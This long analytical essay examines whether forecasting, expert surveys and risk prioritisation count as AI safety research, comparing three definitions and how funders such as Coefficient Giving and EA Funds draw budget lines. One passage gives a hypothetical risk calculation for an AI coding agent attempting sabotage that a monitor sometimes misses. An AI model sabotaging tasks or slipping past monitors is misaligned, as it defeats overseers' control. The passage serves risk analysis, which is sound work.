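Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that their definition is so liberal that it becomes trivial. They answer with examples of research on the ethics and politics of AI that it excludes:

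- Some philosophers ask whether the people who exercise power through AI systems do so legitimately, which isn't naturally a question about harm.
- Others value transparency for its own sake, and want people to be able to understand important decisions whether or not this prevents any damage.
- Work on algorithmic recourse explains a decision to the person it went against, such as a rejected loan applicant, and may help her to challenge it. It doesn't necessarily improve the system's later decisions.
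- Research on accountability is mainly about justice for people whom AI has already harmed.
- More optimistic projects look for ways that technology could improve life, for example through new forms of political representation.

These examples show that the definition isn't trivial. They help less with forecasting, because they all concern values and none is a survey, a measurement or a prediction. A funder may worry more that a clever applicant can attach a harm-reduction aim to almost any empirical study of AI. Even a team training a more powerful model could claim that it wants a careful company to get there first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that poor projects will rank low, so letting them into the field does little harm. The strength of that answer depends on how well the funder can rank projects.

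Fearnley and Habli's *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces how the meaning of "safety" has widened, without defending a definition. It uses the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of concept creep, the gradual expansion of concepts to do with harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The concept crept horizontally when people applied it to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and vertically when they applied it to milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act.

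Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the discipline behind safety standards for products such as cars and industrial electronics. In that field, a system is safe if it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that the meaning of safety in AI has crept outward to include new kinds of problems, such as systemic injustice and existential risk, and milder psychological harms, such as damage to emotional wellbeing.

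Whether AI safety has widened depends on the starting point. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety", so for them social harms need to be added. Fearnley and Habli start from an older engineering tradition, so on their account existential risk is one of the later additions.

Proponents of the wider meaning argue that it makes people who assess an AI system's risks more likely to consider the whole range of harms and how those harms interact. They say it could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "harm" can mean a broken leg or the spread of misinformation, a developer has to state which harms the safety case covers and why some matter more than others.

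The drawbacks of broadening the definition of safety include quarrels within the field and an unmanageable workload. After the 2023 AI safety summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to making the American agency that protects workers from physical injury also responsible for discrimination and layoffs. Fearnley and Habli add that blurring safety with other good properties can make "safetywashing" easier, where people present improvements in a model's general capabilities as progress on safety. They don't conclude that the broader definition is good or bad overall, but they ask researchers to be explicit about what they mean by safety.

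Fearnley and Habli write about which harms count, so their paper doesn't directly settle which kinds of research do. But their starting point helps people who estimate risks. Safety science usually defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and treats risk assessment as a basic part of the job. Estimating the probability of a harm was therefore safety work before this creep began, and estimating extinction risk from AI applies the same activity to a new harm. As with the comparison to Rasmussen's reactor study, this supports the case for risk estimates more than the case for timelines.

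### Forecasting in two international projects

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* for policymakers, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Under the heading of AI safety, the report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage those risks.

Their opening chapter has a section on capabilities by 2030, which includes four scenarios it treats as plausible. In these scenarios, from the intergovernmental organisation OECD, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The section also includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, Josh Rosenberg's organisation. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made between 2018 and 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters,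 who are skilled generalists.

This shows that people who write about AI safety find forecasts useful, but it is weak evidence that forecasting is safety research. The same chapter explains how neural networks learn, and that doesn't make deep learning a branch of AI safety. Bengio and colleagues also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts from this edition, partly to complement the work of a United Nations panel. The edition therefore covers fewer of the harms that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to include, while adding more specific forecasts.

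*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is better evidence because it is a list of research priorities. It was written after a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It covers only technical AI safety research, not policy research, but its part on risk assessment has a section on "Downstream impact assessment and forecasting", which includes predicting progress in AI capabilities. The methods listed there include probabilistic risk assessment, which Rasmussen's team used for reactors, and structured ways of combining expert judgments. The paper justifies forecasting partly by its use in deciding which tests and audits are needed.

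In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) keep forecasting in the list and call assessing and predicting AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized in current research". As an example, they cite a study of a ChatGPT forum where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before the mainstream press reported on it. They also call assessing loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". If they are right, excluding prediction from AI safety would leave out much of what researchers can currently do to assess loss of control, one of the field's central worries.

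These documents aren't independent. Yoshua Bengio chaired the international report and helped plan both Singapore conferences, and the Singapore lists draw on the international report. Song and colleagues also tried to include research topics that participants suggested, which tends to produce a long list. They use "technical" loosely enough to cover studies of AI's effects on jobs and education.

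Both Singapore lists are themselves a form of prioritisation, since they are meant to direct money and effort within AI safety. Neither has a section on comparing AI risk with pandemics or any other cause.

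## The view that safety research is technical work on AI systems

Some people think a project counts as AI safety research only if it aims to reduce harm from AI, is about AI systems themselves, and uses methods that an engineer or machine-learning researcher would recognise.

One version of this view is the Engineering Conception, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe but reject. Safety engineers try to reduce harm from things that people build. They identify hazards (ways that using a system could go wrong), analyse risk by working out how likely each hazard is, and manage risk by recommending changes that would lower the total risk. For example, an engineer studying the cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might notice that it could push a wet mop into a socket, estimate how often it would do so, and recommend socket covers.

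Many people think AI developers should learn from safety engineering. The Engineering Conception goes further and counts a project as AI safety only to the extent that it applies safety engineering's methods to AI. A lot of technical work meets this condition. For example, researchers who check how a model handles unfamiliar inputs are doing much the same thing as an engineer who tests a component's reliability.

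Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the condition excludes useful work that relies on other methods. But people who use narrow definitions tend to have practical reasons for them.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown think tank, defines AI safety as an area of machine-learning research in a series of introductory papers. CSET begins by contrasting machine learning with older kinds of engineering. Engineers can use control theory to show that a complex aircraft system has an extremely low chance of failure, but nobody can yet offer a similar guarantee for a machine-learning system.

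CSET describes AI safety as the search for technical solutions to this problem. Robustness means that a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, assurance means that its operators can analyse and understand it, and specification means that it does what its designer intended. CSET says other problems, such as training people to work with AI systems, also deserve "substantial attention", but it leaves them out of the series.

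Machine-learning researchers have used similar language. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presents the field as four technical problems: withstanding hazards, identifying hazards, steering what a system does, and reducing hazards when people deploy it.

### How to apply a narrow rule to a paper

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) needed a rule that different people could apply consistently to count AI safety papers. Under this rule, a paper counts if its main subject is "directly and proximately related" to making sure that AI systems do their intended job in real-world use, with few harmful side effects.

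Suppose a paper reports that a model for reading chest X-rays is less accurate on scans from an unfamiliar machine, and proposes a way to detect those scans. This paper counts as safety research under ETO's definition because its main subject is whether the system works safely in a new setting. A paper that introduces a training method to make models more accurate in general, and adds a paragraph about the benefits for patients, probably doesn't count. Accuracy helps with safety only indirectly, and ETO says a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article isn't enough.

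ETO says an article on how to make AI systems follow utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for wellbeing, probably counts as safety research. An article arguing that developers should prefer utilitarianism to duty-based ethics probably doesn't. The side effects also have to be direct, so an article on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise some types of government doesn't count.

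Some non-technical research can also count under the rule, such as work on governance or user training that deals with things that affect how a system performs. Public policy papers are less likely to count, because they usually address incentives for developers to build safer systems rather than how to build them. Polls of researchers and studies of AI safety research usually don't count. If a paper's subject or its relevance to AI is unclear, ETO assumes that it doesn't count.

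Research agendas usually don't count as safety research on this view either. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a research agenda, so even the paper that gave the field its technical meaning might not count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023), however, explicitly includes work that sets out technical problems and argues that solving them would reduce existential risk.

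To apply the rule to a large collection of papers, ETO trained a classifier. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. The staff then wrote 83 simple tests, most of which checked for keywords, phrases or publication dates, and used them to train the classifier. Judged by the staff's labels, the classifier was right about 73.1% of the papers it marked as AI safety, and it found 79.8% of the papers the staff had marked.

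### What a narrow definition offers

If a funder limits her "AI safety" programme to technical work, her applicants will share many of their methods, and she can ask machine-learning researchers to review all the proposals. Those reviewers may be poor judges of a study that uses the history of nuclear weapons and superconductors to predict how suddenly AI will advance.

Technical results are also often easy to check. If one team claims that nobody can fool its image classifier by altering a few pixels, another team can try to do so within days, whereas it may not be possible to check a forecast about 2050 until that year.

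A narrow definition also makes it easier to notice when technical safety work is neglected. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, only about 2% of AI research. Newer figures on ETO's *ai safety* page show 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organisation, or 21% of the world's output, which implies a total of roughly 56,000. If the count included every survey and essay about when AI will arrive, it could rise quickly even if work on making systems safe did not grow.

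The fourth advantage is that applicants can't qualify merely by attaching a harm-reduction aim to whatever they study. Under ETO's rule, a paper's main subject has to be how to make systems work safely.

Despite these advantages, counting works less well than it first appears. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), sorted papers into safety and ethics with keyword lists and a language model. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares their categories with a separate classification of 4,317 of the same papers. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, the separate classification put only 27.3% under safety, with 31% under reliability and 32.1% under general machine learning. Agreement on ethics papers was 81.1%.

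Much of the gap comes from disagreement about which technical work counts as safety. Roytburg and Miller include robustness and explainability, while the other scheme classes them as reliability. Combining the safety and reliability classes to match the broader meaning still brings agreement only to 58.3%. So people can agree that AI safety is technical work and still get very different totals.

Some classifiers rely more on a paper's motivation than on its subject matter. *RAFT* (2021), a benchmark for automatic text classification, includes a task on safety research about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A paper counts only if concern about such AI motivated it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* passes this test, but a paper on fooling the cameras of self-driving cars would probably fail it, even though it would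 probably pass ETO's rule.

### The seven cases on the narrow view

The interpretability study and the test for dangerous biological capability both count as AI safety work. ETO usually includes explainability and testing in AI safety, and an engineer would call the biological test hazard identification.

On this view, the expert survey on general AI is not safety work because it polls researchers, and the comparison of two safety agendas is not because it studies safety research rather than AI systems. The comparison of AI risk with pandemic risk is even further from the workings of any particular system. A funder who adopted this view would therefore need a separate budget for advice on which safety work to fund.

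Research on time horizons is harder to classify. It seems technical because it involves experiments on AI systems, but the experiments measure how much a system can do, and a longer horizon may simply make the system a better product. ETO's rule would probably exclude such a study unless its main subject was a dangerous ability or a failure in use.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give Carlsmith's report, which argues for an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, as an example of work that the Engineering Conception excludes. But it isn't obvious why an engineer should exclude it.

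### Risk analysis is already part of engineering

If safety engineers analyse risk, defining AI safety as engineering does not by itself exclude estimates of AI risk. Carlsmith's method even resembles the one Rasmussen's team used for reactors.

The best reply is probably that Rasmussen's team had failure records to base its probabilities on, while Carlsmith had to rely on argument and judgment. On this reply, a risk estimate can be AI safety research if its numbers come from tests of real systems.

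Suppose an AI agent attempts sabotage in one of every 1,000 coding tasks during testing, and a monitoring program misses one attempt in 50. If real use resembles the tests, about one task in 50,000 will contain sabotage that the monitor misses. An engineer would recognise this as risk analysis and could use it to decide whether the monitor is good enough. She couldn't use an estimate of the chance of human extinction this century in the same way, because no existing records or tests supply the numbers needed to calculate it.

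This reply is reasonable, but it makes the boundary depend on how much evidence people have, so the same question about AI could move into the field as the data improved. It also excludes the harms with the least data, including those that many safety researchers fear most. Not all technical researchers would accept this exclusion, since the Singapore Consensus covers only technical research and still lists structured expert judgment as a way to assess risk.

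### What technical experts ranked highest

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers which technical work would do the most to reduce severe harm from AI. Their list of 105 research areas in 20 categories leaves out governance and concentrates on work that examines or changes a model or its immediate surroundings, so it should fit the narrow view fairly well. Respondents rated only areas in the categories they knew.

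For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale. One was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues scored each area by multiplying the average ratings for the two statements, so the highest possible score was 25.

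The top area, with 21.25, was "Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns". It includes forecasting which new abilities will appear as developers build larger models. Researchers in this area look for scaling laws, which are mathematical relationships between a model's performance and things like its size or the amount of its training data. They can fit a curve to results from smaller models and extend it to larger ones.

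Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers came second with 20.22, and tests for deception and related abilities came third with 20.19. Six of the top ten areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, while traditional machine-learning theory did badly.

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to take the survey and got usable answers from 53. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and only four rated its tractability. All three gave it 5 for importance. If one had given it 4, its score would have fallen to about 19.8 and it would have come third. Respondents may also have favoured their own specialities.

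Support for evaluations is a little firmer. Research on detecting hidden or previously unmeasured capabilities scored 18.59 among sixteen raters, and research on evaluation methods scored 17.4 among about as many. O'Brien and colleagues still ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many.

The narrow view can easily include evaluations, since testing a system is technical work. The top-ranked area is harder to include because it involves forecasting. A defender of the narrow view can reply that scaling research uses experiments on real models, and that other researchers can check its predictions when a larger model is ready. A survey about when general AI will arrive has neither feature. This reply seems right, but it means that the narrow view can't exclude forecasting as such. It also brings research on time horizons closer to counting as safety work.

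One respondent worried that the dual-use capabilities this research enables could offset its safety benefits. If so, defining safety research as technical work on AI systems doesn't ensure that everything called safety research improves safety on balance, because a project can fit that definition and still help someone build more powerful systems.

O'Brien and colleagues called the subject of their survey "AI Reliability & Security" in their May 2025 report, but the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Expert Survey: AI Safety & Security Research Priorities*. The survey would fail ETO's rule under either title because it is a poll of researchers.

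### Which research AI will speed up first

A forecast can also affect which technical projects make sense. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* is about the order in which AI will make different areas of AI research ten times faster. Safety researchers could fall far behind if AI speeds up work on more powerful systems two years before it speeds up work on safety. If safety work speeds up first, they might solve important problems before anyone urgently needs the answers.

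The post compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful or efficient. It scores each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how easily researchers can tell whether they have succeeded and whether they are short of labour or computing power. A higher score means AI should be able to speed up the work more easily. The post combines the author's own judgments with ratings from three AI models, then takes a weighted average.

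Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, scored highest at 7.35. Tests for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, and alignment theory scored lowest at 4.04. The author spent about a week on the question and warned that the weights were very uncertain.

A commenter argued that the scores for task length were wrong because, as AI systems take on longer tasks, capabilities researchers will need longer tests to see whether a change has worked, while many safety experiments could stay short. The author was willing to defer on this point. But with the post's weights, even giving every safety area a 10 for task length and every capabilities area a 1 would only shrink the gap from 1.24 points to about 0.2. The commenter's argument would change the order only if task length also deserved more weight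 than the author gave it.

If the forecast is right and AI will soon handle most of the engineering, the post suggests that technical researchers should spend more of their time on new ideas and on working out how AI could cause harm. It also suggests that they write detailed project proposals that AI systems could carry out, and turn more safety problems into ones with a clear measure of success.

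That last suggestion weakens part of the case for a narrow definition. The post rates alignment theory 1.38 out of 10 for feedback quality and interpretability 3.88, compared with 9.12 for making training more efficient. These are rough judgments, but they suggest that some technical safety research is also hard to check.

Someone who holds the narrow view can reply that a fact may matter to a field without being part of it. The price of computer chips affects which experiments a safety team can afford, but few people would call a study of chip prices AI safety research. The same could be true of a forecast about automation.

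This is a good reply, and it also applies to timelines and expert surveys. But the comparison with chip prices is imperfect, because an economist can study chip prices without knowing anything about AI safety, whereas writing the post required reading safety papers and asking what researchers do all day. The post recommends interviewing specialists in each area to improve the forecast, so a better forecast would depend on the knowledge of the people whose technical work it is meant to guide.

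## The view that forecasting and prioritisation are a separate field that supports safety

On a third view, forecasting AI progress and comparing projects form a separate field, and safety researchers are among those who use its results. Someone who holds this view can accept that a forecast about automated research should guide technical work without calling the forecast technical work.

On this view, forecasting and prioritisation research supports AI safety as a weather service supports shipping. Weather forecasts save lives when captains heed them and avoid storms, but meteorologists don't design hulls, and a naval architect would be a poor judge of their methods.

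Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute proposed something like this in the discussion below *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He argued that funders should treat "AI measurement" as an important domain alongside technical AI safety research, AI governance and AI field-building. People working in this domain would produce evidence for the other three by studying when AI will reach various levels of capability, how likely it is to help with biological or cyber attacks, how large its benefits will be, and what particular policies would achieve. One policy he mentioned is DNA synthesis screening, where companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. A forecast of how much screening would reduce the risk could help an official decide whether to require it.

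Rosenberg disclosed that he has an interest in the proposal. He runs the institute, which he co-founded with Philip Tetlock and others, and he says most of its funding has gone to forecasting about AI or to automating forecasting research. A funding domain called "AI measurement" would suit the institute well. His interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but support from people who wouldn't receive the money would make it more credible.

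### A method or a subject

Forecasting is a method and AI measurement is a subject, so fields defined by them would cover different work. A field of forecasting would include predictions about elections and drug trials, which a field of AI measurement would exclude. But a field of AI measurement could include METR's work on time horizons, which doesn't require anyone to state a probability.

The argument for a field defined by its method is that forecasters' skills and standards carry over from one subject to another. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting describes two such standards, accuracy and relevance, neither of which is specific to AI. An accurate forecaster gives high probabilities to things that happen and is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events she rates at 70% occur. A relevant forecast helps someone choose what to do. A rise in a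 candidate's chance of winning from 45% to 60% doesn't have clear policy implications for most people. A conditional forecast, such as one of emissions under a particular carbon tax, is often more useful.

An employee of Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give money to charity, distinguished several kinds of forecasting grants in a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated*. Some pay for more accurate techniques, some for spreading the practice, for instance through new platforms, some for building forecasting into influential institutions, and some for organisations whose forecasts many people use. The employee thought that more money for precision was probably not worthwhile, because no important institution would respond differently to a 63% forecast than to a 65% one.

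The same employee had investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed saw good forecasts as something like a side-effect. They valued the process, in which staff had to come up with useful questions, say exactly where they disagreed and break their reasoning into parts. If they were right, the field mainly produces better reasoning inside other organisations, and making forecasts is partly a way to achieve that.

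*Forecasting is Way Overrated* argues that people who like forecasting look for problems to use it on, as enthusiasts did with blockchain, when they should start with a problem and then choose a tool. This criticism weakens the case for a field of forecasting more than the case for a field of AI measurement. A funder who wants to know how soon AI could help someone make a pathogen might pay for a panel of forecasters, a laboratory experiment or an analysis of past test results, and all three could count as AI measurement.

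However, a field defined by its subject needs people who know that subject. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* imagined a spectrum of questions from geopolitics to chess. Superforecasters are good at short-term questions about geopolitics, but to predict the best chess move, people would ask a chess player. The commenter didn't know where long-term forecasts about AI belonged on this spectrum. If they are closer to chess, the new field would have to recruit many of its members from technical safety research, which would make it less separate than its supporters suggest.

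### The 2019 case for strategy research

Rozendal and colleagues made a case for prioritisation in 2019. They argued that existential risk reduction needed more strategy research, partly because information isn't much use without a strategy. For example, someone might learn that scientists have found a better way to write genes. Without some idea of which developments matter and why, she can't tell whether she should do anything differently.

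Rozendal and colleagues thought strategy research was most valuable when a community roughly knew its goal, was unlikely to change it, and didn't know how best to reach it. They thought existential risk reduction fit this description. People disagreed about when an AI takeoff would happen, how the total risk was divided between causes, and whether civilisation would recover from a collapse. Rozendal and colleagues also worried about people acting before they understood the situation. For example, a campaigner who approached the wrong policymakers, or the right ones badly, could make governments less likely to take existential risk seriously.

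They then proposed a model of when each level of research deserves more money. The levels are values, strategy and tactics, and the total value of research at each level follows an S-curve as the field matures:

- Progress is slow at first. Researchers haven't settled the questions at the level above, and the problems at their own level are vague and tangled.
- It then speeds up, because researchers can spot irrelevant projects in advance and each good result suggests several new questions.
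- It slows down again once people have either answered the big questions or found them intractable. By this time the next level down has got through its own slow start, so extra money does more good there.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that five equal grants for strategy research would produce 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 units of value in that order. A funder who has made three of them has gained 9 units and would gain 3 more from the fourth. If a grant for tactics research would now produce 4 units, the next grant should go to tactics, although strategy research has produced much more so far.

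Rozendal and colleagues' rule of thumb was to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". They believed this level was strategy for existential risk. They recommended that donors fund new strategy organisations and accept that some would fail. Like Rosenberg, they had a stake in the conclusion, since the article was partly a case for founding Convergence.

This model has no separate curve for AI timelines and assumes that informing research goes on at every level. The value of a timeline study therefore depends on the strategy or tactics research that uses it.

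Rozendal and colleagues show that people were very uncertain about strategy, but this doesn't establish the conclusion, because in their model people could be this uncertain at any point on the curve. People are uncertain in the early phase, when another grant achieves little, and they may still be uncertain in the late phase if the remaining questions are intractable. The conclusion requires strategy research to be in the middle phase, or close enough that it is worth funding the work needed to get there.

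A commenter named Max thought there was very little room for useful strategy research done without data or knowledge of tactics, and believed that effective altruists had mostly exhausted it in existential risk. Organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute had already put a lot of resources into strategy, and Max would have expected to name more good results from the previous five years if further work were highly valuable. Max expected further progress to look more like executives debating their company's strategy in a meeting than Newton working out his theory of mechanics, and was reluctant to call such debate research.

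David Kristoffersson, who co-wrote the article, agreed that strategy research with no data or tactics wouldn't be useful. But he thought researchers could do valuable work with a fairly small amount of both, and that deciding which data to gather was itself a strategic question. Rozendal responded to the comparison with executives by saying that their discussions raise questions somebody has to research. He added that companies can use profit to tell whether a strategy is working, but people trying to prevent extinction can't.

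Max replied that the two sides were making different predictions and that Convergence could prove the pessimists wrong by producing valuable strategy research within a few years. It was a good suggestion, but nobody said what would count as valuable, so each side could probably have claimed to be right.

The disagreement matters less for AI forecasting than for strategy research in general. Max thought some valuable informing research was still easy to do, such as gathering better data on the inputs and outputs of AI development or listing capability milestones for forecasters. Much of this would count as AI measurement. A funder who agreed with Max might stop paying for essays on how to divide money between existential risks but still fund measurements of time horizons.

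Rozendal and colleagues accepted that strategy research takes time to produce useful results, so the case for acting on current best guesses is stronger the more likely it is that human-level AI will arrive soon. They were too uncertain about timelines to assume that they were short, and they thought that rushing could do harm. But their argument still means that a funder needs at least a rough AI timeline to decide how much strategy research to pay for.

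### How funders have drawn the line

For a while, one of the largest funders in this area treated forecasting as separate. In 2025, the website hosting Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance listed "Forecasting" and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" as different focus areas, both under global catastrophic risks. Technical safety researchers had their own call for proposals, and Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025) described 21 kinds of project they could seek funding for.

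After the organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving, it ran a Forecasting Fund. It says the fund supported forecasting platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments on questions relevant to its other work, and projects that encouraged people to use forecasts in high-stakes decisions. It closed the fund on 30 March 2026 but still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

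Coefficient Giving may still have regarded forecasting as a distinct kind of work after closing its forecasting fund. A summary on a research-funding website, My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, lists "model evaluation and forecasting" among the fields in which the funder wants to build capacity, alongside technical alignment research and AI governance.

The separate budget never covered all forecasting about AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited research on AI timelines and takeoff speeds (how fast AI would improve once it became very capable). It also invited reference class forecasting, in which researchers estimate how likely something is from how often similar things have happened. When Open Philanthropy announced its forecasting programme, the commenter who compared geopolitics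 with chess expected such a split. To the commenter, Epoch, which studies trends in AI, seemed more about AI than forecasting, so its grants would probably come from elsewhere.

EA Funds, which makes grants with money from many donors, launched its Transformative AI Fund in 2026 to replace an older fund for the long-term future. It said the new fund would mainly make grants in technical AI safety and AI governance, along with areas that support these, "such as field-building and forecasting". This clearly states the third view, though forecasters must apply to the same fund as everyone else. Grants are typically below $150,000, so the fund suits a pilot study better than a large multi-year panel.

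EA Funds describes forecasting differently to donors. Its *Transformative AI Fund* lists forecasting alongside technical research and policy analysis among the activities through which projects "directly contribute" to reducing catastrophic risk. Forecasters can apply under either description. The inconsistency suggests that the staff don't think it matters much whether forecasting supports safety work or is part of it.

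### What a separate budget changes

The budget a proposal falls under determines which other proposals it competes with and what the funder will ask about it. This can make a large difference, as Coefficient Giving's two calls show.

Its forecasting team handled the call on AI for forecasting. The team planned to judge projects mainly by how likely they were to succeed and how much they could then improve high-stakes decisions. A focus on global catastrophic risks would help an application but wasn't essential, and the team expected only a minority of projects to deal with such risks directly. Applicants to the governance call had to show a plausible way to make a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe.

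Suppose one team has designed software that makes forecasts on any subject slightly more accurate, and another wants to use ordinary methods to survey experts about how people could lose control of AI systems. The software would suit the forecasting call, where it would compete with proposals such as other forecasting tools and AI fact-checkers. It would be a weak candidate under the governance call, where it might compete with a plan for making AI companies liable for the damage they cause, because its link to AI catastrophe is so indirect. The survey would probably do better under the governance call than under the forecasting call, since its methods aren't new but its subject is what the funder cares about.

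A commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated* welcomed the closure of the Forecasting Fund because forecasting projects would presumably now have to meet the same criteria as everything else in the funds that took them over. The commenter thought this would make the grants more useful. The post's author was also glad that the fund had closed, but saw arguments for and against a separate budget and expected Coefficient Giving to keep spending at least $5 million a year on forecasting.

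When someone argued that Rosenberg's institute would have to meet a much higher standard if people judged it as an AI organisation, he agreed that it was broadly right to consider its work alongside other AI-related grants. His "AI measurement" would then be one part of a funder's spending on AI. Forecasters wouldn't have to present their work as a policy proposal or a technical method, but the funder could still move money from forecasting to interpretability if that did more good.

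Merging the budgets would probably hurt general forecasting most. The commenter who wrote about Epoch thought most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants, and was most enthusiastic about forecasting closely tied to AI. A programme officer who agreed would keep a few AI forecasting projects and drop much of the rest.

### Who pays for supporting work?

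The main objection to the third view is practical. If forecasting merely supports safety work, funders may cut it first when they need to save money, and nobody in particular will feel responsible for it.

*QURI is moving into maintenance mode* reports that QURI stopped developing new software and doing new research after about seven years. QURI created Squiggle and maintained Guesstimate, two tools that researchers use to calculate with uncertain quantities. Its founder said in a comment that most funders connected with effective altruism now focus on areas such as technical AI safety or biological risk, and that raising money for QURI's kind of work had been harder. The FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund had been interested in it, but both "closed fairly quickly". The founder left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind.

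This fits the objection, but the founder's reasons for leaving included a shortage of money for computing, growing concern about short timelines, and a belief that the new job would do more good. QURI also has enough committed funding to maintain its software for at least four years. The Future Fund's closure is weak evidence about forecasting, because the fund stopped all its grants when its backer's exchange went bankrupt.

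The end of the Forecasting Fund is better evidence. Coefficient Giving had planned to award about $8–10 million through its call on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. In February 2026, less than three weeks after applications closed, it said it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer projects than announced. Around the same time, it expected its giving to AI governance to grow.

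One reason to worry that supporting work belongs to nobody is that it can be worth funding even when no single programme gains enough to pay for it alone. Suppose a forecasting study costs $1 million and would be worth $400,000 to each of three programmes, one for technical safety, one for governance and one for field-building. Its total value of $1.2 million exceeds its cost, but a programme that paid for it alone would lose $600,000, so each would rather wait for another to pay. Another commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated* pointed out that some decision-makers would use forecasts in their work but have no mandate to spend money on them.

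One reply is that a separate field with its own budget is meant to solve this problem by making someone responsible for funding work that everyone uses. Supporting work isn't always underfunded, either. EA Funds also classes field-building as support, and it says there is already a lot of infrastructure for finding and developing people, though much less for starting new organisations.

It may also be right to cut supporting work first in some cases. For example, a funder who will spend everything on interpretability regardless has no use for another timeline forecast. But supporting work can become more valuable as budgets grow. A prioritisation study that makes a budget 1% more effective is worth $100,000 if the budget is $10 million and $1 million if it is $100 million. EA Funds expects far more money to reach this area over the next few years, which is a reason to spend more on working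 out where it should go.

These replies address the worry about ownership better than the worry about cuts. The Forecasting Fund had its own budget and staff, but Coefficient Giving could still end it with one decision. If several funds each paid for some forecasting, ending all of it would take several decisions. Someone who thinks forecasting is a separate field might therefore prefer to spread its funding across several funds.

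### The seven cases compared

On the third view, the interpretability study is AI safety research. The expert survey, the argument-based estimate of catastrophic risk and the comparison of two safety agendas belong to the supporting field, because they reduce harm only if other people act on them. Measuring time horizons also belongs there, even though it involves experiments on AI systems, because it produces a trend that others can use in planning.

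The test for dangerous biological capability is harder to classify. It looks like ordinary safety work when a company uses the result to choose safeguards for the model it tested, but more like measurement when someone repeats the test on successive models to see how fast the danger is growing. Funders haven't settled how to classify such work either. Coefficient Giving's governance call puts model evaluations under "technical AI governance", while Open Philanthropy had a separate call for work on capability evaluation.

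Comparing AI risk with pandemic risk also belongs to the supporting field, but it supports more than AI safety. An "AI measurement" programme would have little reason to pay for advice on whether to fund vaccines, so the money would have to come from a funder willing to spend on either problem.

The table shows whether each project counts as AI safety research on the three views.

| Project | Any research aimed at reducing harm from AI | Technical work on AI systems | Separate supporting field |
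|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study | Yes, if it aims to reduce harm | Yes | Yes |
| Test for dangerous biological capability | Yes | Yes | Borderline: safety research or measurement |
| Measurement of time horizons | Depends on its aim | Probably not, unless it is mainly about a danger or failure | No, supporting work |
| Expert survey on general AI | Depends on its aim | No | No, supporting work |
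| Argued estimate of catastrophe | Yes | Probably not, unless the numbers come from tests of real systems | No, supporting work |
| Comparison of two safety agendas | Yes | No | No, supporting work |
| Comparison of AI risk with pandemic risk | Probably not | No | No, supporting work for funders of any cause |

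## Whether knowing timelines and risks changes what people do

Forecasts can support safety work only if they change what someone does. The broad view's case for counting forecasts as AI safety research also depends on this.

Decision theorists measure the usefulness of an answer by its value of information, which is how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if she gets the answer before deciding. Even a true and surprising answer has no value in this sense if it leaves the decision unchanged.

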